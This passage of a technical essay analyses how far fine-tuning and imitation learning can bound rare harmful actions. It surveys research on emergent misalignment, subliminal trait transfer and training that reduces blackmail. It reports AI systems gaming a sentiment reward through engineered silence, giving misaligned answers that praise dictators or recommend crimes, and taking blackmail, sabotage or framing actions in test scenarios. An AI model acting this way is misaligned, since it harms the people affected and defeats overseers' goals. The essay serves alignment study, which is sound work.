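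D ≥ log [1 / (1 − s)]

Rearranging this gives

s ≤ 1 − exp(−D)

A learner reaches this limit if it keeps the demonstrator's proportions among all other responses. At D = 0.01, the limit is about 1%, or 10,000 deletions in a million responses. Small divergences per token also add up. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token response has a D of 5, which gives an almost useless limit of 99.3%. To guarantee no more than one deletion in a million responses, D would have to be about a millionth of a nat, or two billionths of a nat per token for a 500-token response.

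These are upper bounds, not predictions. Two learners with a D of 5 have the same expected loss, but one may differ from the demonstrator only in its choice of words and never delete a file, while the other may delete files constantly. The earlier guarantees about average reward don't help much either, because they assume a limit on how much reward a single failure can lose.

Demonstrations can't prove that the demonstrator never takes an action. If 10,000 independent demonstrations contain no example of it, the demonstrator's rate could still be as high as 0.03%, at the 95% confidence level.

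### Limiting the ratio of probabilities

A different guarantee does protect against rare events. Suppose that for every response y,

q(y) ≤ c × p(y)

where c is a constant. Adding up the responses that make up an event shows that the learner's probability for any event is at most c times the demonstrator's. The next table compares this with the two KL divergences. It gives the largest number of times, on average, that a learner could take an action in a million responses.

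| Demonstrator takes the action | Forward KL of 0.01 | Reverse KL of 0.01 | Ratio of at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in a million responses | 10,000 | 1,600 | 2 |
| Once in a billion responses | 10,000 | 800 | 0.002 |
| Never | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

A finite reverse KL rules out anything the demonstrator never does, but it allows large increases in things the demonstrator does very rarely.

The ratios between the learner's and the demonstrator's token probabilities multiply over a response. If the learner's probability for each token is at most 1.01 times the demonstrator's, the ratio for a 500-token response can reach about 145. Even then, an action that the demonstrator takes once in a billion responses would occur at most about once in seven million of the learner's responses.

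Ordinary fine-tuning gives no such guarantee. The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so no finite c is large enough if there is any context in which the demonstrator would never write some token. A learner's probabilities must also sum to one, so it can't lower all of them at once to be safe, and needs some way to abstain instead.

### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that can ask the demonstrator to act in its place. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it uses only the models with enough weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks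 the demonstrator to act.

For example, one plausible model might give A and B 50% each, while another gives A 60%, B 30% and C 10%. The imitator then chooses A 50% of the time and B 30%, never chooses C, and asks the demonstrator for help the other 20% of the time. If the first model is right, the demonstrator chooses A in half of those cases, so A happens 60% of the time in total, which is 1.2 times the demonstrator's own rate. In general, the ratio at each step is at most one plus the chance of asking, provided the right model is among those considered.

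Under the same condition, an event that is impossible for the demonstrator is also impossible for the imitator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that an event sufficiently unlikely for the demonstrator stays unlikely for the imitator over a long run, though their upper bound on the imitator's probability shrinks much more slowly than the demonstrator's probability. Their proof covers environments that never reset, where the imitator can't recover from a disaster by starting a new episode.

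The guarantee can fail, because the imitator may drop the right model. The chance that this ever happens is at most α divided by that model's initial weight, where α is a parameter that sets how much weight a model needs to be kept. Reducing α lowers this bound but leads to more questions. The proven limit on the number of questions grows as 1/α³, so lowering the permitted failure probability from 1% to one in a million multiplies that limit by a trillion.

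The imitator did far better than this in a small simulation. It recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, choosing among about half a million models of the human agent it was replacing. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. Only three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help in about 4% of those. But one of the models described the demonstrator exactly, which is the method's hardest requirement to meet. No list of models is likely to contain an exact description of a person. Developers would also have to choose α without knowing the right model's initial weight.

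### Staying close to a learned imitator

Developers use a KL penalty in reinforcement learning partly to prevent strange behaviour. The penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, which is usually trained to imitate text written by people. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to this imitator may not keep the model's behaviour close to that of the people it imitates.

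In their simplest example, the demonstrator never takes an action that the imitator takes 0.5% of the time. The forward KL from demonstrator to imitator is only 0.005. A new policy that also takes the action 0.5% of the time has zero KL from the imitator but infinite KL from the demonstrator.

Reinforcement learning can also make a rare behaviour common. If the imitator follows some strategy in a share s of episodes, a policy that always follows it can have a KL from the imitator as low as log(1/s). This is 4.6 nats for the 1% share that a forward KL of 0.01 allows. A limit of 10 nats allows a policy that always follows a strategy the imitator follows once in 22,000 episodes.

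The paper's main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model and gives shorter programs more weight. For each model of the demonstrator, there is another that predicts the same actions until some new event occurs and reward-maximising actions afterwards. Both fit all data from before the event equally well. If the change adds 20 bits to the program, the imitator must assign the altered models a probability of at least about one in a million, and a policy can switch to their behaviour while staying within about 14 nats of KL divergence from the imitator. More demonstrations help only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

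Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument using the Mixtral base model as the imitator. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 20 nats per episode, the agent used many of them early to establish a pattern of mutual silence, which then took few more to continue. A judge model preferred the base model's teaching in 89% of comparisons. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent was silent less consistently, but the judge still preferred the base model in 85% of comparisons.

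Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns an unrealistic algorithm and that the experiment doesn't directly confirm it. The silence could also occur with an imitator that matches its data accurately. The researchers consider it implausible that one in 22,000 real conversations would look like this, but they didn't count, and web text contains plenty of broken transcripts. After several empty turns, another may well be the most likely continuation. The fault would then lie in treating web text as a trusted demonstrator. The argument also depends on an optimiser that seeks out the rare behaviour, since a model sampled directly after fine-tuning would show it only rarely.

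They propose using the cautious imitator as the reference. Its probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's while the right model is under consideration, so a policy within 10 nats of it is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

All of this is consistent with the distribution-matching account. A model can have a low forward KL and still, on rare occasions, act differently from the demonstrator. Reinforcement learning then optimises a different objective, which may favour those rare actions.

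### Prompts outside the training data

Because fine-tuning minimises an average over training prompts, a kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the data adds only 0.005 nats to the forward KL even if the learner is 5 nats away from the demonstrator on it. A kind that never appears adds nothing. A perfect match in training therefore doesn't determine behaviour outside the training data, as with the robot that located a cup by the bowl beside it. That behaviour depends on the starting model and on how changes to shared parameters affect other inputs. In language models, these changes can affect behaviour much further from the training data.

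### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, then asked it questions unrelated to code. The model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives their rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 chosen in advance. When the requests presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

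The control suggests that the model learns about the writer as well as the code. For example, a pretrained model might assign a probability of 99.9% to the writer being careful and 0.1% to the writer being malicious. If careful writers supply insecure code without warning 1% of the time and malicious writers do so 50% of the time, then by Bayes' rule the probability of a malicious writer rises to 5% after one insecure answer, 71% after two, and 99% after three. If the user asked for insecure code for a course, both kinds of writer would supply it, so the probabilities would not change. Gradient training isn't Bayesian updating, but it may have a similar effect if the model already represents different kinds of writer and uses those representations on every topic.

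OpenAI researchers found evidence for such representations in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects produced emergent misalignment, but good advice on the same subjects did not. The researchers then looked for directions in the model's internal activations that became more active after the harmful training. Steering the original GPT-4o along one of these, which they called a toxic persona, made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction suppressed the misalignment. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples also reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

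Nadaf identified a similar set of directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being taught, so the experiment doesn't show that misaligned answers can be prevented without also preventing that behaviour. The security-course control also failed at this scale, because models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained on insecure code.

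The persona explanation has another gap. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some models give harmful answers but still describe themselves as aligned. If a model had simply adopted a malicious character, we might expect it to describe itself as misaligned, although such a character could also lie.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, which controls for any general damage from fine-tuning. Misalignment appeared late in training, and in the runs that showed it, stopping just before it appeared preserved 93% of the trained coding behaviour on average.

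Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report less encouraging results on avoiding it. In most runs, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, and none produced a clearly better-aligned model at a similar loss. The two results may be compatible, because the loss can keep falling after a model has mostly acquired the behaviour a test measures. If so, a developer who stops early accepts a slightly worse match to the demonstrations in exchange for better behaviour elsewhere.

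The distribution-matching account neither predicts nor rules out emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code also answers unrelated questions badly. The loss measures only how well the model matches the code, so two models that match it perfectly have the same loss even if only one of them answers other questions well. The results contradict only the further assumption that narrow training has narrow effects.

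### Subliminal learning

Training data can also change behaviour on subjects it never mentions. In 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model instructed to love a certain animal wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that wasn't a number and used the rest to fine-tune a student that started from the same model as the teacher. The student then named the teacher's animal more often when asked for its favourite.

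In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 examples and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a setting called rank. The rate for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 10.3% at rank 512. When they removed the standard system prompt at test time, the rate at rank 32 was only 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they called it an artefact of LoRA.

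That conclusion was too broad. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, when they trained all its weights. Contrary to earlier belief, the teacher and student also don't have to start from the same weights, but the effect is much stronger when they do. In their tests, when both came from the same model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more than any control student did, with a median gain among those students of 35 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of pretraining data were different, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

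Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why a shared starting point helps. Let Δ be a small change to the parameters that gave the teacher its preference, and J the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about JΔ. A small training step on the squared difference moves the student by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ, and the inner product of this movement with Δ is a positive multiple of

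‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. So the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, even if the inputs have nothing to do with animals. The argument covers one small step and doesn't determine how much the student's answers about animals will change.

It also assumes that the teacher's parameters differ from the student's, but in the experiment with wolves only the teacher's prompt differed. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that such a prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector because it helps to predict the numbers. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the acquired preference. Preferences for animals whose vectors had no effect on the original model's answers also failed to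 transfer.

The numbers themselves carry a signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched their overall frequencies but had no other pattern. Training on these draws preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in the larger OLMo models. Removing words about animals from the data therefore leaves a distribution that still depends on the teacher's preference.

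On the training prompts, the student learns the teacher's slightly unusual numbers, as expected from distribution matching. Distribution matching does not explain the student's new answers about animals, because these come from the parameters that the two tasks share. The student's preference can also differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes acquired a stronger preference for a related colour than for the one their teacher preferred.

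### Demonstrations that carry over to distant situations

Developers would like good behaviour to spread in the same way. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time, averaged over the three scenarios. The researchers fine-tuned it on several sets of demonstrations.

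| Demonstrations | Training tokens | Gave in to temptation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, temptation refused | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, refused with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice demonstrations were much less like the test than the other demonstrations, because in them a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave an opinion, whereas in the test the model had to act. Yet 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour, while training on the near-copies did not reduce misalignment on Anthropic's held-out audits.

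Kutasov and colleagues obtained the ethical reasoning by giving the model that wrote the demonstrations an extra instruction to consider its values, then deleting the instruction before training. The learner therefore matched the behaviour of a demonstrator whose full prompt it couldn't see. If the hidden prompt contains facts the learner needs, this can teach it to guess, but here the aim was to make the prompted behaviour the default.

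They conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. The results fit this, but the better demonstrations also differed in other ways. A final rewrite had matched the advice to Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and without it the model gave in 19% of the time. The rewrite may have improved the reasoning, the recommended actions or both. Varying the explanations while keeping the recommendations fixed would help separate these effects.

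Training on text other than demonstrations also helped. Training on documents about those principles and on stories about AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few of the texts resembled the test.

The weak result from plain refusals comes closest to contradicting the distribution-matching account, since every demonstration refused a temptation much like those in the test. A model that matched the demonstrations perfectly would always refuse on the training prompts, but the test used new prompts, which the account doesn't cover. Testing the model on its training scenarios would show whether it had failed to fit the demonstrations or had fitted them without generalizing to new prompts. The other comparisons lie outside the account. A learner could match either the near-copies or the advice perfectly, and which would help more on prompts found in neither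 dataset can't be predicted from the loss on one of them.
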